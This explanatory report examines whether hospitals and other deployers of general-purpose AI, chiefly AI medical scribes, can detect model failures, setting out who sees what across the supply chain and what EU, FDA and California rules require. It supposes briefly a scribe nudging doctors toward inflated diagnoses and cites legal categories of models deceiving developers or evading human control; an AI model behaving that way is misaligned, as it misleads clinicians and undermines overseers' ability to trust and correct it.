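# Whether organizations that deploy general-purpose AI models can detect failures in them

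## Who stands between the model and the harm, and what detecting a failure involves

A general-purpose AI model, also called a foundation model, is trained on broad data and can be used for many different tasks. Large language models, which read and write text, are the best-known kind. Few of the organizations that rely on these models built them. Hospitals, banks and public agencies mostly rent them, often as part of another company's product, and cannot inspect how the models work internally. The models make mistakes, some of which can hurt people. Somebody has to find a mistake before it can be fixed, and people disagree about who that should be.

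Lawyers and engineers call the businesses involved a supply chain. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, sorts them by what they do. A developer trains the model. EU law calls the developer a "provider", which in medicine means a doctor or hospital. An integrator builds the model into a product, and a deployer uses that product in its own work. There is usually also a cloud host, which owns the computers that run the model. These roles overlap a good deal in practice. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which does research, sells access to its models and runs its own chatbot.

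### From the model to the signed note

Medical note-writing illustrates the whole chain. An AI scribe is software that listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's note. Abridge, which makes one, has more than 300 health systems as customers and handles more than 100 million conversations a year. The product has two main parts, according to Abridge's *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*. Speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript, and a second system turns the transcript into a draft. Asawa, Sanders and Gupta (2026), in *Early Access Impact Results from OpenAI’s GPT-5.5*, say that Abridge uses both models it trained itself and outside models, such as OpenAI's, but they do not specify which model drafts which part of a note.

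In a typical chain, a developer trains a language model and a cloud host runs it. An integrator sends the model transcripts and prompts, which are written instructions, and sells the result to a hospital. A doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs it.

The developer knows the model best, because it has the weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves), the training data and its own test results. But it may not be able to see the model in use. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither the logs nor what customers send and receive. Microsoft likewise does not give OpenAI access to prompts and outputs on its Azure cloud. When an integrator buys directly from the developer, the developer also hosts the model and can see it in use, though how much it may look at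 depends on the contract.

The host is closer to the traffic, but it looks for misuse rather than model failures. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS staff review content only where a developer makes review a condition of access, as Anthropic does for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. In those cases AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days but does not pass them to Anthropic. Microsoft's reviewers can open samples that its abuse monitoring has flagged. A clinic note that names the wrong painkiller looks like ordinary use, so a search for misuse is unlikely to catch it.

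The integrator has its own prompts, the transcript, the draft and sometimes a record of the doctor's edits. It can also run tests. Before using GPT-5.5, Asawa and colleagues compared it with GPT-5.2 on medical questions, and they write that Abridge does this with every new model. But the integrator cannot inspect the weights of a model it rents, and it does not see what happens to the patient after the visit.

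Hospitals have the patient's later history, such as an abnormal test result or a reversed prescription, which everyone upstream lacks. They depend on the vendor for much other information. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) relied on the AI scribe's maker for figures on how heavily doctors at the University of California, Davis edited their drafts. Because of technical problems, the company could supply them for only 960 of 7,545 notes. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a medical group that ran its own trial found it difficult to validate the models independently because they are proprietary, so it judged their outputs instead.

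| Party | Can see | Ordinarily cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, training data, its own test results | Prompts and outputs on another company's cloud; patients |
| Cloud host | Its servers and logs; some prompts and outputs, for a limited time | Training data; whether a note is true |
| Integrator | Its own prompts, transcripts, drafts, some edits | Weights and training data of rented models; patient outcomes |
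| Hospital | Signed notes, medical records, patient outcomes | The integrator's prompts, the host's logs, often the model version |
| Doctor | The visit itself and one draft at a time | Nearly everything upstream; other doctors' drafts |

Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party sees the components it manages, and typically nobody sees them all. Secrecy explains only part of this, because a risk can go unseen even when no upstream company withholds information. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that some risks come from combining several companies' technology and appear only when someone uses the finished system.

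### The four steps of detection

To detect a failure, someone has to notice an odd result, recognize it as a failure, attribute it to the model and report it. Any one of these steps can go wrong even when the other three are working.

Errors in a note are hard to notice because many of them are omissions. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations, none involving a real patient, through three commercial scribes. AI models searched the resulting 565 notes for errors, and other runs of AI models tried to refute each candidate. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Clinicians who checked samples of the surviving errors upheld 20 of 21 in one sitting and 12 of 12 in another. The 31.3% figure holds only for the standard of review used, because the rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. In a re-reviewed sample, a more lenient instruction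 raised the share of candidates accepted from 9.3% to 79.0%. In one example of an omission, the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the draft contained a prescription and nothing on allergies.

An omission leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong. A doctor can strike out an invented sentence on sight, as *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) explains, but to catch an omission she has to reconstruct the visit from memory, which is much of the work the scribe was supposed to save her. The Davis doctors found omissions in 18% of the 356 notes they rated and invented content in 11.5%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the work of Fox and colleagues, reports that AI checkers perform near chance at spotting what a note leaves out, so a hospital can't simply hand the job to a second AI.

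Recognition fails when the doctor reads the faulty line and lets it stand. Two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations, where none could have happened. Notes normally have an examination section, so a tired reader may well pass over it. The best experimental evidence comes from radiology. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers rated 45.5% of the images correctly, down from 82.3%, and inexperienced readers rated 19.8% correctly, down from 79.7%, even though they could see the image the whole time. The AI was simulated and was wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, so those percentages can't be carried over to a clinic. The experiment also can't distinguish readers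 who saw no conflict between the image and the suggestion from readers who saw one and deferred.

A doctor with a scribe often has less to go on. The recording of the visit is the ground truth against which someone can check the scribe's output, but it isn't kept for long. UCSF Health, the health system of the University of California, San Francisco, deletes recordings within 30 days. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* lets organizations delete both the recording and the transcript once a clinician has signed the summary, unless they need them to monitor the tool. There are good privacy reasons for this, but if a patient has an allergic reaction three months later, it may be impossible to establish whether she had mentioned the allergy.

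In one of the notes that Fox and colleagues examined, ibuprofen had become nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. If the doctor catches an error like this, she can correct the note, but preventing it from happening again depends on the cause, because a bad microphone needs a different fix from a bad model. The fault could lie in the audio, the speech recognition, the integrator's prompt, the language model or the way the host runs it. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* reports that note quality changed with the prompt and, when the prompt stayed the same, with the model. An organization can see only the prompts it wrote itself, as *Position is Power* (2025) points out, so it cannot tell whether a bias comes from those prompts, from an earlier company's prompts or from the combination.

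Records would help, but *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* finds no established standards for audit trails of note generation, and Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier from any of the three products. A hospital with a well-drafted contract may do better than outside testers. It seems sensible for the hospital to establish only that the scribe caused the failure and leave the rest to the integrator, but then someone other than the deployer completes the detection.

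The last step is reporting. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied comments that doctors at UCSF could type into the scribe's app after a visit. They found 467 comments across 50,123 encounters, a rate of 0.93%. Of 470 physicians, 415 never left a comment, while one user left 151. Dai and colleagues warn against treating a lack of comments as satisfaction, since a doctor may fix an error without reporting it. In the Davis pilot, the hospital asked doctors to rate particular notes, and they had some concern about roughly a third of them. The two hospitals measured different things, so the gap between a third and one percent is not an estimate of underreporting, but some of it probably comes from asking doctors for feedback rather than waiting for them to offer it.

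### Six kinds of failure

How hard the four steps are depends on what has gone wrong. The simplest kind of failure is a *single wrong output*, as in the nifedipine example. One doctor can see all the evidence that it is wrong that same day, if she looks for it.

A model with *poor performance on local cases* may do well in general but have a high error rate on one clinic's language, drugs or patients. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that an AI scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into *plantenzorg*, which is Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient was having no fun. Errors like these are easy to spot, but to find out whether the scribe garbles Dutch drug names more often than English ones, the clinic has to count errors over many notes and have something to compare the count with.

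A *change of version* can make an earlier count useless. Abridge's *Innovation at the Speed of Trust* announced new models for particular medical specialties in December 2025, and elsewhere Abridge promises that clinicians "simply experience better notes, automatically." Even if notes improve on average, an update can make one kind of note worse. Some changes are also silent updates, which alter how a system behaves without public disclosure.

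In a *serving fault*, the model is sound but the host runs it badly. For example, a software error might cut off the end of long transcripts. The notes would then omit whatever patients brought up last, which is often what worried them most. Doctors would see scattered omissions much like the ordinary ones, and the developer's tests on its own machines would pass.

A *rare error shared by all users* of a model is also hard to detect. Organizations that build on the same model inherit the same flaws, and *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes how a flaw in a single model update can spread to countless products downstream. Abridge's own figures can illustrate the difficulty. Suppose that a model makes a dangerous mistake once in a million notes, that each of 100 million yearly conversations produces one note, and that 300 health systems share them equally. The mistake then happens about 100 times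 a year. Each health system writes about 333,000 notes a year and encounters the mistake about once every three years, probably with a different doctor each time, so each doctor sees it as an isolated error.

The remaining kind is *behavior that looks normal in any one output*. Abridge reports that at one customer, Riverside Health, doctors documented 14% more diagnoses per encounter in the categories that raise payments to US health plans for sicker patients. The company attributes this to more precise documentation of the care doctors gave, which may be right. But if a scribe were nudging doctors to list conditions their patients barely have, each note would read just as well and the total would rise too. To find out which explanation was true, someone would have to see the total, suspect it and go back to the patients.

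### What a deployer can be asked to do

For which of these six kinds of failure can the deployer complete all four steps, and how much work would that take? The amount of work matters because deployers could detect many failures with enough labor. A hospital could keep every recording and pay a second doctor to compare it with the note. This would catch most single wrong outputs, but the hospital would probably lose whatever the scribe had saved. Methods that take less work are still limited by people's patience. The rating form in the Davis pilot took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, yet most of the 31 volunteer doctors rated fewer than the 20 notes the hospital had asked for.

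Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) write in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that companies that adapt a model may lack the access or information to find the risks they create, while the original developer is unlikely to foresee everything that others will do with it. They are writing about companies that modify models, but a hospital that only uses one has, if anything, less access.

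There are three competing views about who should detect failures. The first is that deployers should, because only they see the model's work alongside real cases and outcomes, and the law already requires some of them to monitor it. The second is that developers must, because only they can look inside the model, know when they have changed it, and repair it for everyone at once. The third is that many deployers have to pool their reports, because a failure that is rare or faint in any one hospital becomes visible only when someone compares them.

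## The case for leaving detection to deployers

The first argument for leaving detection to deployers is that the same output can be harmless in one setting and a failure in another. If an AI scribe leaves out that a patient has just come back from Ghana, it probably won't matter to an eye clinic, but a doctor treating a fever may miss malaria. A developer can't tell whether that omission is a failure without knowing what the note is for.

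*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about fairness. In one of its examples, a developer trains a model to avoid racist language. That would suit most chatbots, but the model might be no use to someone searching old property deeds for racially restrictive covenants, the clauses that kept people of certain races from owning or occupying a home. Developers therefore can't settle in advance what counts as fair for every user. The paper argues that deployers should measure fairness in each use because they are closer to the people affected.

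Deployers also learn what happened after the model was used. A hospital has its patients' later records, and a bank knows which borrowers repaid. This information has gaps, though. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid, so its records don't show which rejections were mistakes.

Privacy terms give deployers a further advantage. Some customers sign zero-retention agreements, under which the developer generally stores no prompts or outputs once the model has answered. Hospitals have good reason to want such terms, but without stored outputs the developer can't go back and check for failures. This advantage depends on contracts, which the parties could rewrite.

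Finally, a deployer can stop using a faulty model faster than the developer can withdraw it. A hospital whose AI scribe invents drug names can switch it off in one ward that afternoon. A developer that withdraws a model cuts off every customer, including those for whom it works well, so it will want stronger evidence before it acts. Teichmann makes the related legal argument that duties should fall on whoever has control. Deployers control who uses a system, for which tasks and with what human checks.

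### Recurring local validation

The most developed version of this argument comes from medicine and concerns clinical prediction models, which estimate risks such as a patient's chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Developers usually test such a model on data from the place where they built it, then on data from one or a few other places, a step called external validation. External validation is often the last test before doctors start using the model.

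Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, argue that passing external validation proves little about how a model will perform at the next hospital. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, write that performance varies because patients and measurement methods differ between places and change over time. Some models also use data about how a hospital delivers care. Youssef and colleagues write that if a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. They point to the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning tool. After critics questioned its local performance, its developer announced that it would tune the model to each hospital's patients.

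Youssef and colleagues want each hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it. The hospital first runs the model on old records, where it already knows the outcomes. It then runs the model in silent mode, recording predictions about current patients without acting on them. Staff compare the predictions with what happened and use the results to tune the model to the hospital. The hospital repeats the testing at intervals after doctors start using the model, because patients and practices change. These later results are harder to interpret, because a correct alert can look like a false alarm if it leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient never becomes ill.

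The proposal is a two-page argument, and it does not compare hospitals that validate locally with hospitals that don't. *Clinical Domain*, a governance guide for academic medical centers, reports that a sepsis system at Cleveland Clinic found 46% more cases than older tools across more than 760,000 patient encounters, with a tenth of the false alerts. The guide attributes this partly to rigorous local validation and sustained monitoring. But the figures compare a new tool with old ones, so they can't show how much of the gain came from validation rather than a better model.

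The argument is somewhat weaker for language models. A hospital usually finds out eventually whether a patient had sepsis, but to learn whether a note was complete, someone has to compare it with the recording. A hospital also generally can't retrain a model it rents, so it loses much of the benefit Youssef and colleagues hoped to gain from local data. The same model may also draft notes in one department and answer patients' messages in another, and each use needs its own test.

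Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, adapt the idea to radiology and include general-purpose models. A radiology department would keep a profile of how each AI tool performs on particular scanners, protocols and groups of patients, much as a hospital keeps an antibiogram, a summary of which antibiotics work against its local bacteria. Departments without data scientists could start by comparing the AI's output with radiologists' readings on a representative set of local cases, then track how often radiologists override the tool. Awais and Rehman expect hospitals to validate tools, but they warn that retraining one will almost always require the vendor's involvement and a regulator's review.

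They also call ground truth a bottleneck, because no department can have experts review every case. They suggest reviewing a sample that includes cases where the radiologist disagreed with the AI, missed findings that surfaced as safety events, and cases colleagues have discussed at review meetings. This saves a lot of labor, but it favors errors someone has already noticed. When a radiologist wrongly defers to the AI, there is no disagreement to sample, and the error may stay hidden until the patient is harmed. A random sample would avoid this problem but take more labor.

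A standard sample-size calculation gives a rough idea of how much work local validation takes. Suppose that a scribe makes a serious error in 1% of notes and an update raises this to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a hospital would have to check about 2,300 notes from before the update and 2,300 from after it. At five minutes a note, each round takes about 190 hours. Tracking common errors requires fewer notes. If omissions rose from 18% of notes, the rate that doctors at Davis found, to 27%, about 330 notes in each round would be enough. Local validation is therefore practical for frequent failures, but for rare ones it soon takes more staff time than most hospitals would commit.

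Raman and colleagues want deployers to record which social groups their users belong to, and to disclose how a system stores and uses personal history and what people use it for. They define deployers as organizations that build a model into an application, whether for customers or for their own staff, so some of these requests would fall on an integrator such as Abridge. They ask for group records because average accuracy can hide a failure. Speech recognition, for instance, consistently does worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A scribe could thus write good notes for most of a hospital's patients and poor ones for these speakers, and without group labels the hospital might never find out. Collecting the labels carries its own risk, particularly for non-citizens and queer people, so Raman and colleagues recommend restricting who can see them.

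They also want tests before and after deployment, on real and artificial data, and by insiders and outsiders. Tests before deployment can cover only the uses that someone has thought of. Incident reports cover real use, but they depend on people realizing that a system has harmed them. For example, a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool cannot tell from the rejection that the tool was biased.

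### Rules that rely on deployers

The EU's AI Act puts part of this view into law for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must monitor such a system according to its instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider, which for a finished system is usually the integrator. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the national authority without undue delay and suspend use. If it identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately and then the authority. Teichmann notes that deployers must also keep any of the system's automatic logs they control for at least six months.

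Information from deployers helps the provider meet two duties. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyze data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authority as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due within 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, and sooner for deaths and some other cases.

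The Act thus leaves deployers much of the work of noticing and recognizing failures, and providers most of the work of attributing them. But a deployer has to suspect the AI before it knows that it has anything to report, because the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to serious harm. For example, a hospital that blames an allergic reaction on a forgetful doctor will not report it to the company that made the AI scribe.

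Deployers do not have to do any of this yet. Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act, including those in Article 26. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, those duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. A scribe would fall under the later date, but only if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

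It is less clear whether the postponement covers Articles 72 and 73. White & Case describe it as limited to Chapter III, and these articles are in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading they have applied since 2 August 2026. They may have little practical effect before the later dates, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III.

In the United States, the closest equivalent for hospitals is voluntary. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published joint guidance in September 2025. It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, look for evidence that it works on local patients, and monitor it after deployment, with more effort where the risk is greater. It also encourages them to report safety events confidentially to independent bodies. The two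 organizations said a voluntary certification would follow. Such a certificate could show that a hospital has a process for monitoring its AI, but not how many failures the process catches.

### The doctors' version

The American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, accepts much of the argument from context. In its position on the federal government's 2025 AI action plan, it called clinical experts "uniquely qualified" to judge whether a tool is valid for a given medical use. But it does not conclude that doctors should be responsible for the tool's errors.

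On 29 October 2026 the AMA published a brief on liability for clinical AI. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and that it targets vendors' indemnification clauses, the contract terms that settle who covers the cost of a claim. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA reasons that physicians don't control much of the development and deployment of clinical AI, so nobody should expect them to keep it from harming patients.

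The word "deployer" covers both hospitals and the doctors who work in them. A hospital can decide to monitor a tool, keep records and negotiate with the vendor, while a doctor mostly sees one output at a time. The AMA gives the example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results. The doctor may be unable to check what data the system received, but the hospital might be able to, because it manages the records.

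Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the AMA went further in November. It called for laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product they use as intended injures a patient, and to make AI companies disclose performance data and product limitations. The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in moving liability elsewhere, as do the other parties. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring, arguing that flaws are hard to identify in a "black box". AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the US regulator to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. In an Alabama case over a patient's death, the developer of a heart-screening tool escaped liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors.

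Hospitals don't want the job of detecting failures. This is awkward for the view that they should do it, but doesn't refute it, because contracts and courts can decide who pays for a failure without changing who is able to detect it. Liability may still affect what people report, since a doctor who reports a bad note may be admitting that she signed it.

### Finding the cause

Context clearly helps a deployer notice a failure and recognize it as one, but it helps only partly with attribution. A hospital is well placed to work out whether a bad note harmed a patient, because it can ask the doctor whether she relied on the note and see what she prescribed. It would have a much harder time working out why the note was bad.

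Suppose reviewers at a hospital find that omissions doubled in March. A new clinic may have started using the scribe, a flu outbreak may have shortened visits, or someone may have moved the microphones. The hospital can check all of these more easily than its suppliers can. If it rules them out, the cause probably lies with one of the suppliers. But a new model, a rewritten prompt and a serving fault could all look the same to the hospital, because each could increase omissions from about the same date. An organization that writes its own prompts can also test whether a rewritten prompt caused the increase by running the old and new prompts on the same transcripts.

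Raman and colleagues acknowledge that when a system discriminates, it is often unclear whether the cause is the original model, a deployer's changes or misuse. Without better information about who supplies whom, developers and deployers can each blame the other while the harm continues. Raman and colleagues therefore ask developers to disclose which organizations use their models and in what fields, so even their case for leaving detection to deployers depends on developers' help.

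A hospital can protect its own patients without knowing what caused a failure, by switching off its AI scribe and going back to typing notes. But other hospitals whose scribes rely on the same faulty component will keep using it until someone traces the fault and warns them.

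## The case for keeping detection with developers

A developer can trace a fault in its model by running experiments that nobody downstream can. Suppose a hospital complains that its notes have been leaving out allergies since March. The developer can run an affected transcript through the February and March versions of the model with the same prompt, repeating each run many times because a language model can answer the same input differently. If the March version omits the allergy far more often, the update is probably to blame. If the two versions do equally well, the developer can check whether the host is running the model properly. It can also search the training data for notes that omit allergies. The hospital may not have access to the February version, or even know that the model changed.

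The developer knows when the model has changed because it made the change. It can test a new version before release, give it to a few customers first and withdraw it if errors rise. Hospitals that check for themselves repeat one another's work. By the earlier estimate, a hospital needs about 190 hours of reading per round to tell whether serious errors have doubled from 1% of notes to 2%. If 300 health systems each did this, they would spend about 57,000 hours in total. The developer could read ten times as many notes as a single hospital with a thirtieth of that labor, but it would learn only the average error rate, not the rate at any one clinic.

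A view across many customers helps a developer most with rare errors. An error that occurs once in a million notes appears about once every three years in each health system, but about 100 times a year across all 300. The developer is unlikely to find 100 bad notes among 100 million by reading them. But once a doctor reports one, the developer can search its logs for similar notes, such as those that name a drug missing from the transcript. It can do this only where it has logs, and cloud hosting and zero-retention contracts often leave it without any.

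A developer can also repair the model for everyone, while a hospital that adds "always list allergies" to its prompt helps only itself. If developers pay for monitoring, they have a reason to release models that need less of it, whereas a hospital can only choose among the models on the market.

### What hospitals and doctors ask for

Hospitals make a version of this argument themselves. The American Hospital Association (AHA) has nearly 5,000 member hospitals and other health care organizations. In its December 2025 *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices*, sent to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, the AHA argues that the "black box" nature of many AI systems makes flaws harder for hospitals to identify. It adds that some hospitals, particularly rural ones and those that serve poorer patients, may lack the staff to monitor AI, and that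 many of these have not deployed AI tools at all. It concludes that the companies that develop and sell a tool should be responsible for keeping it sound after the sale.

The AHA wants the FDA to set monitoring standards for vendors, including performance measures, thresholds that trigger a closer look, and a duty to tell users how the tool is performing. Riskier devices would get more monitoring. The AHA also suggests that reports to the FDA record any shift between a device's training data and the patients it now serves. That would be useful, but it requires both the developer's training data and the hospital's data on its patients.

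The letter contains no figures on how often hospitals miss flaws or how many lack staff. The AHA also asks the FDA to exempt administrative AI and tools that support a clinician's decision without replacing her judgment. It worries that extra requirements would delay useful tools, some of which hospitals need for only a few months. But many general-purpose models are used for administration and decision support, so the AHA's proposed standards would not cover much of what its members use.

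Other medical groups also think developers should do this work. The American College of Surgeons told the FDA that vendors, not surgeons, should be responsible for monitoring, MedTech Dive reports. On 19 October 2026, the AHA sent the agency more recommendations, this time on generative AI (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and clinicians lobbied the FDA that month to hold technology companies responsible, arguing that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it. The telemedicine group ATA Action also called for manufacturers to be held accountable (Pennic, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, 2026).

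The AHA names "vendors and developers" together, but they are different companies when a product is built on a rented model. A hospital usually buys from an integrator, so making the vendor responsible for detecting failures doesn't assign that work to the developer, which has the best view of the model.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). The agency asks for comments and does not propose rules. It also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

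Device makers have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of its possible inputs and outputs. In a passage quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from the regulatory affairs professional society RAPS, the FDA writes that the range may be too large for this to be practical for generative AI. It therefore asks whether it could accept weaker evidence before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards.

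Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the kinds of monitoring the FDA is considering. A device maker could periodically repeat its presale benchmark tests, which would be a good way to catch a bad update but would miss anything the original tests left out. Clinicians could review a sample of real cases, which could reveal omissions if someone had kept the transcripts. The maker could also watch for drift, a change in performance over time, though finding drift doesn't show what caused it. The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work. To monitor scribes, these agents would need to do better than the AI checkers in Fox and colleagues' companion study, which were near chance at spotting omissions.

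The law firm also says the FDA might divide these duties among manufacturers, clinicians, health care institutions, professional societies and standards bodies. At an earlier meeting, the agency's advisers could not settle whether accountability for generative AI devices was a matter for the FDA, for manufacturers or for the health systems that use the devices, according to RAPS.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) makes the case for accepting monitoring data after launch in place of earlier evidence. It argues that a study before sale covers one version of a model and one group of patients, months before launch, and that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, and it expects the change to save them money. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*,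 is more doubtful that it will happen. The FDA has made the same offer for other devices, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept later data. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

Testing before sale can find a failure before it reaches a patient, whereas monitoring finds it only afterwards, and only if someone notices. If a manufacturer monitored its product by waiting for doctors to complain, and received comments at a rate like UCSF's 0.93% of encounters, that monitoring would be a poor substitute for a trial. How much evidence the FDA can safely give up therefore depends on who will do the monitoring and what they will be able to see.

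The agency also asks how a manufacturer should detect changes in another company's model. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, even when another company trained the model inside it. But Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that the other company's decisions can affect what the model refuses to do, how it formats its output and which version is running. For example, a developer might make its model more cautious about drug doses to prevent misuse, and a device that summarizes hospital stays might then start leaving doses out.

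The FDA mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. A contract could require the developer to give notice of updates or keep an old version available. A technical control could be a fixed test that the device maker runs every night, as Innolitics proposed to the FDA in October 2024. The test can show that scores have fallen, but the developer could say what it had changed. The FDA also raises the possibility of a voluntary file in which developers would give it confidential information about their models.

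AI scribes may not be subject to any of this. According to Covington, the FDA does not specify which generative AI functions count as medical devices, and Innolitics thinks documentation tools might not count.

### Industry's replies

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One of them, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), came from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers, model developers and health systems. The FDA had suggested judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber supports this idea and accepts that controls after sale should grow with risk, but it objects to sharp lines between categories because manufacturers might design products to fall just inside a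 more lightly regulated one.

Device makers had set out their position on monitoring in more detail when they answered the FDA's 2025 request, to which the AHA also replied. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that the trade group AdvaMed opposed building a separate system for AI. Manufacturers must already run quality management systems, which are documented procedures for designing, checking and correcting their products. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association said the rules for these systems cover, among other things, feedback, complaints, faulty products and improvements after sale. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that manufacturers already collect device logs and complaints.

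Their argument has some force, because a second set of rules could make companies do the same work twice, and a uniform requirement would demand as much effort for a harmless tool as for a dangerous one. The existing duties also fall on the company that sells the device, as the hospitals want. But complaint handling can't catch an omission that no user notices. Lenz also points out that under the current quality rules, a design change triggers fresh checks after release, but a generative AI device can drift without a distinct design change.

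MedTech Dive reports that the manufacturers' association also suggested that "locked" models, which don't change on their own, may not need monitoring after sale. This argument is more convincing for a model the manufacturer owns than for one it rents, because the developer may replace a rented model. Even an unchanged model can perform worse when a hospital starts treating different patients.

### What the law already asks of developers

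The FDA's questions concern companies that sell devices, but a few newer laws apply directly to the companies that train the models. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, secure them against attack, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

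The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer must make a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. The Code suggests looking for incidents in sources such as media and police reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Under the Code, developers should also make reporting easier for users and for companies that build on their models. These are sensible ways to find out about a disaster, but they are unlikely to reveal an omitted allergy.

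California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a higher threshold. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority. Critical safety incidents include injuries caused by stolen or tampered model weights or by loss of control of a model, some cases in which a model deceives its developer, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. A scribe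 that confused two drugs and killed 60 patients would not qualify, because it would have done none of these things.

| Failure | Must the developer report it under Article 55? | Under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| A scribe names the wrong drug and the doctor corrects it | No | No |
| The doctor misses the error and the patient is seriously harmed | Yes, if the developer learns of the harm and its model's likely role | No |
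| An update raises omissions from 18% of notes to 27%, with no known injury | No | No |
| Notes are worse for speakers of one dialect | Only if this breaches rules protecting fundamental rights | No |
| A scribe nudges doctors to record conditions that patients barely have | Probably not | No |

The table applies only if the model is large enough for the laws to cover it. A speech-recognition model may be too small, even though it can garble a drug name before the language model receives the transcript.

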